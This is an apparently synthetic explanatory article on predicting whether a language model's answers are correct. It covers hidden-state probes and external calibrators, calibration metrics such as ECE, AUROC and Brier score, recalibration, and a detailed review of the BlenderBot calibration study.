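# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from its hidden states, and what to do when the model is closed

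## What it means to predict that an answer is correct

A language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to text, sometimes gives false answers to factual questions. Several lines of research try to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. One of them trains a separate predictor, called an external calibrator. The most direct kind uses the numbers that the language model computes internally while it answers. The companies behind the most widely used models do not show those numbers to customers, so outsiders have to work from the text or from substitutes for the numbers.

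In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model reasoned that it was probably York, but said it was not entirely sure. It then answered "York" with a confidence of 85 out of 100, although the correct answer is Glasgow.

A user would want to be able to trust the number beside "York". If it is 0.85, about 85 of every 100 answers given that number should turn out to be right. Xi and colleagues had also trained a predictor on Qwen3-14B's internal numbers, and it gave the York answer 0.665, which is lower than 0.85 but still well above one half, even though the answer was wrong. We need a large set of answers, with a record of which were right, to tell which of the two sources is more reliable. One answer isn't enough, because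 an event with a probability of 0.665 fails to happen about a third of the time.

Models still answer in such cases partly because of how developers test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

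### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To write a reply, it computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, write this as yⱼ ~ p(· | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), where x is the user's prompt, y₁ to yⱼ₋₁ are the tokens of the reply so far and yⱼ is the next token. Because the pick involves chance, the model can give different answers to the same question each time it is asked.

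The model computes those probabilities from the incoming text in a series of processing steps called layers. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and at each one it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token in the text. That vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, and the model derives the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's hidden state at the latest token. "Hidden" means only that these numbers do not appear in the output; anyone who runs the model on their own machine can save them. A question and answer totaling 200 tokens produces 200 × 40 = 8,000 hidden states, so a user has to decide which ones to read.

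### The external calibrator

Liu and colleagues define the task as learning a function g that takes a question x and an answer y and satisfies

g(x, y) ≈ E[ s(y, y_true) | x, y ],

where y_true is the reference answer and s is a grading function. If s gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, the expected grade on the right-hand side is simply the probability that the answer is correct. In practice g seldom works from the bare strings. Someone first computes a set of features from the question and answer, such as hidden states, token probabilities or the length of the answer, so that the working form is g(question, answer, features).

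To obtain such a function, a researcher collects questions with known answers, has the language model answer them, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits g to predict the marks. The marks are the correctness labels, and the language model is the target model. Once fitted, g needs no reference answers, so it can score answers that nobody has checked. It is "external" because fitting it leaves the target model unchanged. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a predictor that reads only the question, the answer and optionally the target model's name. The term also fits a predictor that reads hidden states, since only the features differ. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, puts separately trained models that judge correctness under one heading and probes of internal states under another, although a probe (a small classifier on frozen hidden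 states) trained on correctness labels belongs under both.

The score is for one particular answer. If Qwen3-14B answers the same question with "York" on one attempt and "Glasgow" on the next, a good g gives the two answers different scores. A related but different quantity is the probability that a model will get a question right, estimated before it answers. *Position* (2026), an essay on training models to be consistent with themselves, uses the term "question-conditioned calibration" for how well that estimate agrees with later accuracy.

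The meaning of the probability also depends on how answers were graded. In their question-answering experiments, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if a measure of its word overlap with the reference answer reached 0.3. A calibrator trained on those labels predicts whether an answer will pass that test. The test matches correctness closely for short factual answers but less closely for long ones.

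### Other numbers that serve as confidence

The 85 that Qwen3-14B wrote after "York" is a stated confidence, meaning a probability or degree of certainty that the target model expresses in its own output. It takes very little compute to obtain and requires no labelled data. But the model generates it like any other text, and can write "85" for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Xi and colleagues cite work by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a far better predictor of whether a model would submit an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. In their own measurements on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-14B answered 6.6 percent correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 66 percentage points on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently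 remove overconfidence.

The token probabilities are real probabilities that the model computes anyway, but they measure how likely the model is to write those words. A user can multiply the probabilities of all tokens in the answer, or average them so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. Training rewards a plausible continuation of the text, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, and a plausible continuation can be false. The model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Glasgow", "It was Glasgow" and "The city of Glasgow", as Hayes and colleagues point out. The later stages of training, which make a model helpful in conversation, can degrade whatever calibration its token probabilities had, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

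Token probabilities are an especially poor guide to correctness for models that reason in writing before they answer. Xi and colleagues averaged the probabilities of Qwen3-14B's answer tokens on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that this average separated right from wrong answers less well than the model's stated confidence did. This is probably because the reasoning has usually named the answer already, so the model gives the answer tokens probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer is correct.

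A variant avoids the problem of wording by asking the model whether its own answer is true or false. The user gives the model the question and the proposed answer, then compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". The result, called P(True), is still a token probability, and it still relies on the target model to evaluate its own answer.

Repeated sampling offers another signal. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for a co-author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). Such disagreement is good evidence of guessing. Semantic entropy measures it by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Three different dates give ln 3, about 1.10. The answers "It's Paris",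 "Paris" and "London" fall into two groups and give 0.64, and three identical answers give 0.

Hayes and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Measuring agreement also misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, because the samples still agree. Hayes and colleagues also drew repeated samples from Llama-3.1-8B on a set of difficult benchmarks and found that several agreement measures stayed near chance, while the same code worked as expected on easy short questions. Agreement thus seems to be most informative for short factual answers, where guesses can vary widely.

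An external calibrator is trained on a record of which of the target model's past answers were correct, and it can use any of these scores as a feature. The scores themselves, at least in their basic form, are computed without training on such a record.

### Measuring a predictor of correctness

Calibration and discrimination are two separate ways a score can be good. A score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, P(correct | score = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. A score discriminates well if it is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, call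 these two properties absolute and relative confidence.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the scored answers into bins of equal width, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares within each bin the average score with the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | average score in bin b − share correct in bin b |.

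It is 0 for perfect agreement.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score does not change it.

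The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. If the true probability that an answer is correct is q and the predicted probability is p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence raises the expected score. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score alone doesn't show which is at fault.

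An example with ten answers, six of them correct, shows how the three measures differ. Predictor A gives every answer a score of 0.6. Predictor B gives each correct answer 0.9 and each wrong answer 0.8.

| | Score for the 6 correct answers | Score for the 4 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Predictor B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.262 |

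All of A's answers fall into one bin, where the average score and the share correct are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. With ten bins, B's answers fall into two. One bin contains the correct answers, all scored 0.9, which gives a gap of 0.1. The other contains the wrong answers, all scored 0.8, which gives a gap of 0.8. B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. B ranks all 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.262.

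A is slightly better than B on Brier score and clearly better on ECE, but it doesn't help a user decide which of the ten answers to check. With B, the user can accept every answer scored above 0.85 and get six correct answers and no wrong ones.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Geng and colleagues note too. With four bins instead of ten, B's scores of 0.8 and 0.9 fall in the same bin, where the average score is 0.86 and the share correct is 0.6. The ECE drops to 0.26 even though the predictor is the same. Xi and colleagues use 10 bins and Hayes and colleagues use 15, so small differences between ECE figures from different papers mean little.

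AUROC can also mislead. On a mixed set of questions, a predictor can get a high AUROC just by separating the questions the target model usually answers correctly from those it usually gets wrong. Xi and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares correct answers only with incorrect answers to the same question.

### Recalibration

Recalibration passes an existing score through a function fitted on labelled answers. Platt scaling uses the function σ(az + b), where z = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of the score p, and a and b are fitted. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts the result back into a probability. Temperature scaling fits only a divisor for z. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score increases.

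Platt scaling easily fixes Predictor B. With a = 10 and b = −17.92, it turns 0.9 into 0.983 and 0.8 into 0.017. The ECE falls to 0.017 and the Brier score to 0.0003, while the AUROC remains 1. In practice, a and b must come from labelled answers other than those being scored, and the predictions stay calibrated only if new answers follow the same pattern.

Applying a function to predictor A's scores does not improve them. A gives all ten answers a score of 0.6, so any function maps them to the same value and the AUROC stays at 0.5. The best single value is 0.6, which A already gives. To do better, a predictor needs information that A's score does not contain.

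Measurements on real models also show that recalibration can greatly lower the ECE while barely changing the AUROC. Xi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 and left the AUROC at 0.825. On three other sets of questions, the same fitted function lowered the ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274. Recalibration assumes, as Guo and colleagues had noted, that the labelled answers and the new ones come from the same distribution, and these did not. Hayes and colleagues used Platt scaling on the stated confidence of seven language models, which lowered the ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 and left the AUROC at 0.610. Isotonic regression raised their AUROC slightly, to 0.644, which is possible because a flat step in the fitted function turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

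Recalibration is the special case of external calibration in which the only feature is an existing score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares the two. One method fits a and b to the target model's P(True) score on 500 labelled question-answer pairs. Another trains a small add-on network to predict correctness from the question and answer, and this network can rank the answers in a different order from P(True).

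A language model's hidden states may hold information about whether its answer is correct that its scores leave out. Liu and colleagues explain why with a standard result about classifiers. If training by cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, finds the ideal function for predicting a label, then the function's output captures everything in the input that bears on the label. Methods for ordinary classifiers could therefore work by adjusting the output alone. But a language model learns to predict the next token, and the guarantee does not extend to whether its answers are correct. The argument proves only that hidden states can hold extra information about correctness, and experiments are needed to measure how much a given model has.

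### Three levels of access

Which of these methods a person can use depends on how much of the target model they can see, and Liu and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box methods on this basis. A user who sees only text can ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers to the same question. A user who also sees token probabilities, meaning how likely the model was to write each token in its answer, can compute averages, entropies or P(True) from them. Access to hidden states requires control of the machine that runs the model, or a provider willing to share them. A user with this access can train an external calibrator on the hidden states.

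## The first calibrator trained on a chatbot's hidden states

In *Linguistic calibration through metacognition* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues trained what appears to be the first external calibrator on a chatbot's hidden states. The chatbot was the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had released the same year. BlenderBot's developers recommended this version as the most engaging to talk to. A journal published the study in 2022.

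Mielke and colleagues wanted to change the chatbot's tone rather than its accuracy. Listeners may judge how far to trust an answer by whether it opens with "Obviously" or "I'm not sure, but". The chatbot was therefore meant to sound confident when its answer was probably right and doubtful otherwise. This required the probability that each answer was correct, so they trained a calibrator to estimate it.

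### BlenderBot's answers to trivia questions

The questions came from TriviaQA, and BlenderBot answered them without documents, using only what it had learned in training. Three crowdworkers judged each test answer for correctness and sorted its tone into one of four categories: ignoring the question, admitting to not knowing, expressing doubt or sounding confident. In a validation sample, all three judges agreed on correctness for 94 percent of answers but on tone for only 44 percent. Many answers took the form "I don't know, but I know that...", which is hard to classify. BlenderBot's usual settings encouraged such answers by requiring at least 20 tokens, which ruled out a plain "I don't know".

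BlenderBot answered about 4.8 percent of the test questions correctly, yet an automatic tone classifier rated 29 percent of its answers as confident. By the crowdworkers' judgement, only 13.7 percent of the confident answers were right. A larger version with 9.4 billion parameters got 8.5 percent of questions right and sounded confident just as often. Removing the minimum answer length and a ban on repeated phrases raised the smaller model's accuracy to 6.4 percent, but also raised its share of confident answers to 75 percent.

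### From hidden states to a probability

BlenderBot has an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer one token at a time, drawing on the encoder's output. According to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced the model, the 2.7-billion-parameter version has 2 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers.

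The calibrator takes hidden states from both parts. It first passes each state hₜ separately through a linear layer and a GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero:

uₜ = GELU(W₁hₜ + b₁).

Each uₜ has 256 numbers. The next step, max pooling, keeps the largest value that occurs at any token for each of the 256 positions. The result is one vector v of fixed length, however long the question and answer are. Pooling discards the order of the tokens, but a strong signal at a single token can still get through. A small network then turns v into two scores, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect":

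(z_correct, z_incorrect) = W₃ GELU(W₂v + b₂) + b₃.

The probability that the answer is correct is e^z_correct / (e^z_correct + e^z_incorrect).

Mielke and colleagues trained this network on 50,000 TriviaQA questions and BlenderBot's answers to them. A program labelled an answer correct if it contained any accepted form of the reference answer. In a smaller sample that crowdworkers also judged, they accepted 85 percent of the answers the program marked correct, and the program marked correct 91 percent of the answers they accepted. The list of accepted answers can be too narrow. For a question about the tool used to sharpen a knife, the list contained only forms of "steel", so BlenderBot's answer, a whetstone, did not match.

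With the chatbot's accuracy at around 5 percent, the calibrator had only about 2,500 correct answers to learn from among its 50,000 training answers.

### From a probability to a tone

The researchers also fine-tuned BlenderBot to rewrite its answers in a chosen tone. They first added a marker to each of 25,000 training questions for the tone of the original answer, so that the model learned to connect markers with tones. But changing the marker often changed the answer too. With the marker for confidence, only 57 percent of BlenderBot's correct answers stayed correct. In a second round of training, the input also contained the original answer and a marker for whether to keep its content, and 88 percent stayed correct. Human judges found that the tone nearly always matched the marker.

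In the finished pipeline, BlenderBot answers the question, the calibrator scores the answer, and the score determines which marker the rewriting model receives. To choose the cut-offs, Mielke and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 test questions, which they then left out of the evaluation, and looked for the highest share of correct answers among the confident ones. Answers scoring above 0.375 received the marker for confidence, and the rest received the marker for doubt. The cut-off for admitting ignorance came out at 0, so the pipeline never used that marker. Because the cut-off for confidence is below 0.5, the chatbot can sound confident about answers that the calibrator rates as more likely wrong than right.

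One of their hand-picked examples concerns the frogmouth, a bird. BlenderBot had said that frogmouths were a type of amphisbaenia, a group of legless reptiles, and that they lived in fresh water. The rewritten answer was "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." It is still wrong, and its content has changed slightly, but it now includes a warning to the listener.

### Confident answers before and after

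The crowdworkers judged both versions on the remaining test questions. The shares in the table are rounded.

| Tone of the answer | BlenderBot: share of answers | BlenderBot: correct | With calibrator: share of answers | With calibrator: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the question | 2% | – | 0.2% | – |
| Admits to not knowing | 32% | 0.3% | 12% | 2.0% |
| Expresses doubt | 38% | 2.3% | 86% | 4.8% |
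| Sounds confident | 28% | 13.7% | 2% | 38.9% |

The share of confident answers that were correct nearly tripled, from 13.7 to 38.9 percent, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, out of 3,793. BlenderBot had given about 146 answers that were both confident and correct, and the pipeline gave only 28, so it removed the confident tone from most of the right answers as well as the wrong ones. Mielke and colleagues regard the drop in confident answers as unavoidable for a chatbot that is so seldom right.

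Because only 72 answers were confident, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 38.9 percent runs from about 28 to 50 percent. The improvement over BlenderBot's 13.7 percent is still too large to be chance, but some of it seems to come from the rewriting rather than the calibrator. When the researchers requested doubt for every question, whatever the calibrator's score, 0.7 percent of the answers still sounded confident, and 22.2 percent of those were correct. This comparison is noisy because it rests on fewer than 30 answers.

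### Taking the hidden states away

Mielke and colleagues tested whether the calibrator's information came from the hidden states by removing parts of its input and training it again, a method called ablation. They also fine-tuned BERT, a separate and much smaller language model, to predict correctness from the words of the question and answer, without access to BlenderBot's hidden states.

They compared the calibrators by average negative log-likelihood (NLL). If the predicted probability of correctness is p, a correct answer adds −ln p and a wrong one adds −ln(1 − p), so lower is better. Like the Brier score, NLL is lowest on average when p equals the true probability.

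The figures need a baseline, because a calibrator can get a low NLL just by predicting that nearly everything is wrong. A constant guess of 0.048, BlenderBot's overall accuracy, would score

−0.048 ln 0.048 − 0.952 ln 0.952 ≈ 0.146 + 0.047 = 0.193.

The last column of the table gives each calibrator's improvement on that guess.

| Input to the calibrator | ECE, 20 bins | NLL | Improvement on constant guess |
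|---|---|---|---|
| All encoder and decoder states | 0.0176 | 0.1650 | 0.028 |
| Decoder states only | 0.0145 | 0.1628 | 0.030 |
| Encoder states and first decoder state | 0.0061 | 0.1802 | 0.012 |
| First decoder state only | 0.0113 | 0.1786 | 0.014 |
| Text of question and answer (BERT) | 0.0156 | 0.1635 | 0.029 |

The two calibrators without the later decoder states still had the decoder's first state, which BlenderBot computes before writing any of the answer. They therefore had information about the question but not the full answer. The calibrator that used only decoder states also had information about the question, because the decoder uses the encoder's output.

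All five beat the constant guess only slightly. The three that could use the whole answer beat it by about 0.03, and the other two by less than half as much. The first three differ by at most 0.0022, and the table has no error bars, so there is no good reason to rank them. BERT did as well from text as the full calibrator did from hidden states. The full calibrator also scored slightly worse than the one with only decoder states, although its input included those states. Mielke and colleagues acknowledge that a better calibrator could probably make more use of the information.

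They first concluded that questions alone predict correctness as reliably as the full calibrator does, and later softened this to "almost as reliably". The calibrator with encoder states and the first decoder state has the lowest ECE of all, which seems to support the stronger claim, but it also has the worst NLL.

ECE is a poor guide here because nearly all the answers are wrong, so most predictions are close to zero and fall into the same bin or two. *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration, found the same problem in other unbalanced data. When most predictions are in a single bin, ECE does little more than compare the average prediction with the overall share of positive cases. A constant score equal to that share has an ECE of zero, as Predictor A did in the ten-answer example and as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. ECE can even penalize better predictions. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration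 Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event gets an ECE of at least 1/3, while one who always reports 0.5 gets close to zero as the number of events grows.

Always guessing 0.048 would also have an ECE of zero on BlenderBot's answers under the usual definition. But Mielke and colleagues compared the share of correct answers in each bin with the bin's midpoint instead of its average score. The guess falls in the bin from 0 to 0.05, whose midpoint is 0.025, so its ECE would be 0.023, only slightly worse than the full calibrator's 0.0176.

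Mielke and colleagues also judged BERT less robust than the calibrators that used hidden states. They probably based this on the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which was 0.775 for BERT and 0.292 for the full calibrator. But it was also 0.725 for the calibrator that used only decoder states, which had the best NLL. The researchers point out that this measure usually depended on a bin that held one wrong answer with a high score, so it is weak evidence that hidden states helped.

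### What the text already gave away

The wording of a question partly predicted whether BlenderBot would answer it correctly. Mielke and colleagues fitted a simple regression on short phrases and found that correct answers were more likely for questions containing "city is" and less likely for those starting with "Who" or "Which". BERT could learn such patterns, and probably subtler ones, without access to BlenderBot's internals.

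The wording of the answers was even more informative. In the same analysis, phrases such as "I don't" and "but I" went with wrong answers. BlenderBot was badly overconfident, but its confident answers were still about six times as likely to be right as its doubtful ones. A predictor that used only human judgements of the original answers' tone would have done about as well as the full calibrator. It would give each answer the share correct for its tone: 0.003 if the answer admitted ignorance, 0.023 if it expressed doubt and 0.137 if it sounded confident. Leaving out the few answers that ignored the question, its NLL would be about 0.164, compared with 0.165 for the full calibrator. This comparison slightly favours the tone-only predictor, because the three shares come from the same answers used to score it, but with thousands of answers the effect is tiny.

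A calibrator could thus have reached the published score just by detecting when BlenderBot hedged. The inputs to BERT and to the decoder-state calibrators both carried information about hedging, which may be why they did equally well. This would also explain why the calibrators whose input did not include the full answer did worse.

Mielke and colleagues offer some evidence that their calibrator used more than surface patterns. They list the 28 test answers that it gave a probability above 0.5, and no obvious pattern of wording connects them. One said that Peter Parker worked for the Daily Bugle, "but I'm not sure", and was correct. Another, responding to a question about vegetables, said that Aladdin was a type of cabbage. The calibrator gave it a probability of 0.690, but it was wrong. About half of the 28 answers were correct, while their average probability was 0.61. This is a small set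 to judge by eye, and BERT achieved an equal NLL, which suggests that the hidden states added little information beyond the text.

The study showed that a calibrator on hidden states can predict correctness somewhat better than a constant guess, but it left open whether the hidden states were needed. BlenderBot may have had little internal information about which of its answers were right, or a small network with about 2,500 correct examples may have been unable to extract it. Later researchers tested whether hidden states were needed by comparing stronger models' own hidden states with outside sources of information. Others dropped hidden states because users of closed models cannot obtain them. For example, *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) describes the BlenderBot study as the most similar work, but uses a calibrator that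 reads only text.

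## How a hidden-state calibrator is built

The method has changed little since the BlenderBot study. Each step, from marking the answers to recalibrating the scores, involves a choice, and some choices can make a calibrator look better than it is.

### Collecting and marking answers

The training answers should come from the target model, because the calibrator has to predict that model's mistakes. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses probes to measure how much knowledge a model retains, instead pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct one doesn't have to come from the model. A probe trained on these pairs learns to tell true answers from false ones, but it cannot learn how often the model is wrong.

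About a thousand answers marked correct or incorrect may be enough to train a calibrator. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained predictors on sets of 200 to about 20,000 answers. They found that 1,000 answers were almost as useful as 20,000, and that gains were smaller after about 5,000.

The least compute-intensive way to mark an answer is to search it for the reference answer. The search misses correct answers in unexpected wording and accepts wrong answers that happen to contain the right words, such as "It was York, not Glasgow" when the reference answer is "Glasgow". A second language model can handle both cases if it is given the question, the reference and the answer. Kapoor and colleagues used such a grader for open-ended questions and found it a good substitute for human graders, but it requires an extra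 model call for every answer and also makes mistakes. For program code, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses unit tests, which run the code and check its output.

A researcher can estimate how reliable a model is on a question by sampling many answers, grading each one, and calculating the share that are correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. On some questions the model was nearly always right, on others it repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time, and on others it gave more than ten different answers. Agreement alone can't serve as a label for correctness, because the samples can share an error.

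The researcher also has to decide what the correctness label describes. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a model reads a program and judges whether it is correct. If the model rightly judges a program faulty, the label is "incorrect" for the program but "correct" for the model's verdict. The same hidden states can therefore train two different probes, and only the one trained on verdict labels predicts whether the model's own answer is correct.

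The builder must also decide whether to include refusals. Orgad and colleagues left them out because they are easy to classify as incorrect. Including them would raise a calibrator's AUROC without making it better at judging real answers. BlenderBot often admitted ignorance, which may have helped its calibrator in this way.

### How label errors reach the predictor

Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being correct. The grader wrongly rejects a share r of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share s of incorrect ones. The probability that the answer is marked correct is then

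q(1 − r) + (1 − q)s = s + (1 − r − s)q.

A perfectly trained calibrator outputs this number instead of q. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.05, it gives 0.815 when the true probability is 0.9, and 0.135 when the true probability is 0.1. The scores keep their order as long as r and s are the same for all answers and sum to less than 1, so grading errors damage calibration more than ranking. A test set marked by the same grader would not reveal the problem, because the calibrator's scores match that grader's marks.

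In practice, graders make more mistakes on some answers than on others. If string matching rejects correct answers more often when they are long, the calibrator learns to score long answers lower, which also makes its ranking of answers worse. Wrongly accepted answers do the most harm when correct answers are rare. In the BlenderBot study, crowdworkers rejected 15 percent of the answers the program had marked correct. At that rate, about 375 of the roughly 2,500 positive training examples were wrong.

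### Which token to read

Calibrators usually use the hidden state at the final token of the text. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), this is because a model's attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, lets the last token draw on everything before it. Orgad and colleagues tested whether other positions were better by training a separate linear probe for each layer and token position, from the end of the question to the end of the reply, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

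They paid special attention to what they call the exact answer tokens, the ones that would alter whether the answer is correct if they were changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC at four positions for two of the models. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

| Token that the probe reads | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | Mistral-7B: Winobias | Mistral-7B: maths | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B: Winobias | Llama-3-8B: maths |
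|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of the reply | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The last exact answer token is best in every column, with a margin of 0.02 to 0.18 over the last token of the reply. However, using it requires first finding the answer in the text, which Orgad and colleagues did with another language model.

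The probe at the end of the question does well considering that it has no information about the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state there cannot depend on later words. The probe can only estimate whether the model tends to get such questions right, and it would give "York" and "Glasgow" the same score. This is enough to decide whether to send a question to a stronger model, but not to choose between two answers, which a probe on the answer tokens can do. When Orgad and colleagues used such a probe to pick from 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose on all three tasks. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, mainly those on which the model showed no clear preference for the right answer.

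If a model reasons in writing, a calibrator can also read the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, where the model has usually settled on an answer but not yet stated it. The hidden state can then reflect doubts the model has written down. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use these written doubts to calibrate judges, which are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. They instruct each judge to mention any uncertainty before its verdict, then read the hidden state at the last token.

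Pooling avoids having to choose a single token, but averaging can dilute the useful information. If 2 of 200 tokens carry the answer, they get 1 percent of the weight in the average. The BlenderBot calibrator uses max pooling, which doesn't dilute strong values, but the maximum can come from an irrelevant token.

### Which layer to read

Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the middle to later layers. Radharapu and colleagues favour the middle layers. They read layer 16 in their judges with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and layer 32 in those with 70 billion. A likely reason is that the lowest layers have combined little information from different tokens, while the top layer mainly serves to predict the next word.

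The usual procedure is to train one probe per layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set, as *LUMOS* does. The validation questions must be separate from the test questions. Training a probe at each of four token positions in 40 layers gives 160 probes, and the best one's AUROC on the questions used to choose it will overstate how well it performs.

### The linear probe

The simplest predictor multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

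p = σ(w·h + b), where σ is the sigmoid function that Platt scaling also uses.

The weights w and the constant b are the only parts that training changes. For an answer with label y, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, the cross-entropy loss is the same as the negative log-likelihood in the BlenderBot study:

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this loss is (p − y)h with respect to w and p − y with respect to b. Training repeatedly moves w and b a small step against the slope.

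This example shows one training step with only two numbers per hidden state. A correct answer (y = 1) has h = (2, −1), and the probe starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0. The probe gives p = 0.5, with a loss of 0.693. Since p − y = −0.5, the slopes of the loss are (−1, 0.5) for w and −0.5 for b. With a step size of 0.5, the new values are w = (0.5, −0.25) and b = 0.25. The sum for this answer is now 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so p rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.201.

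Suppose the next answer is wrong and has h = (1, 2). The probe gives it a 0.56 probability of being correct. A second training step lowers that to 0.19, while the earlier, correct answer still gets 0.77. The probe's weights are starting to align with a direction along which right and wrong answers differ.

A hidden state has thousands of numbers, often more than there are training answers, so a linear probe can usually fit every training label perfectly, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore restrict the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* rescales each number to the same mean and spread, then uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions that account for 95 percent of the variation. It also penalises large weights and chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation within the training data.

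Restricting the probe to a weighted sum also helps researchers test what the hidden state already encodes. A linear probe can do little more than read that information out, while a large network could learn to judge answers itself. The probe may still pick up something trivial, such as the length of the prompt. In the same code study, a predictor that used only prompt length reached an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. To check that the probe wasn't simply reading prompt length, the study also subtracted the part of each number in the hidden state that length predicts linearly.

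*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* also tests a method that finds a direction from pairs of programs. For each programming problem, the method subtracts the hidden state of a failing program from that of a passing one, then finds the main direction of these differences. The subtraction removes much of what the two programs share, including the difficulty of the problem.

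### Larger networks and more layers

A small neural network can combine the numbers in a hidden state in ways that a weighted sum cannot. *InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also gives the network a much larger input. Its target model, LLaMA-2-7B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. At the last input token, the method saves each layer's hidden state and the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks, which gives 32 × 4,096 × 3 = 393,216 numbers per answer. An encoder, either a convolutional network or a transformer, compresses these into one vector, and a classifier turns the vector into a probability that the answer is correct.

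They trained the encoder with cross-entropy and a contrastive loss, which trains it to give similar vectors to answers with the same label and dissimilar vectors to answers with different labels.

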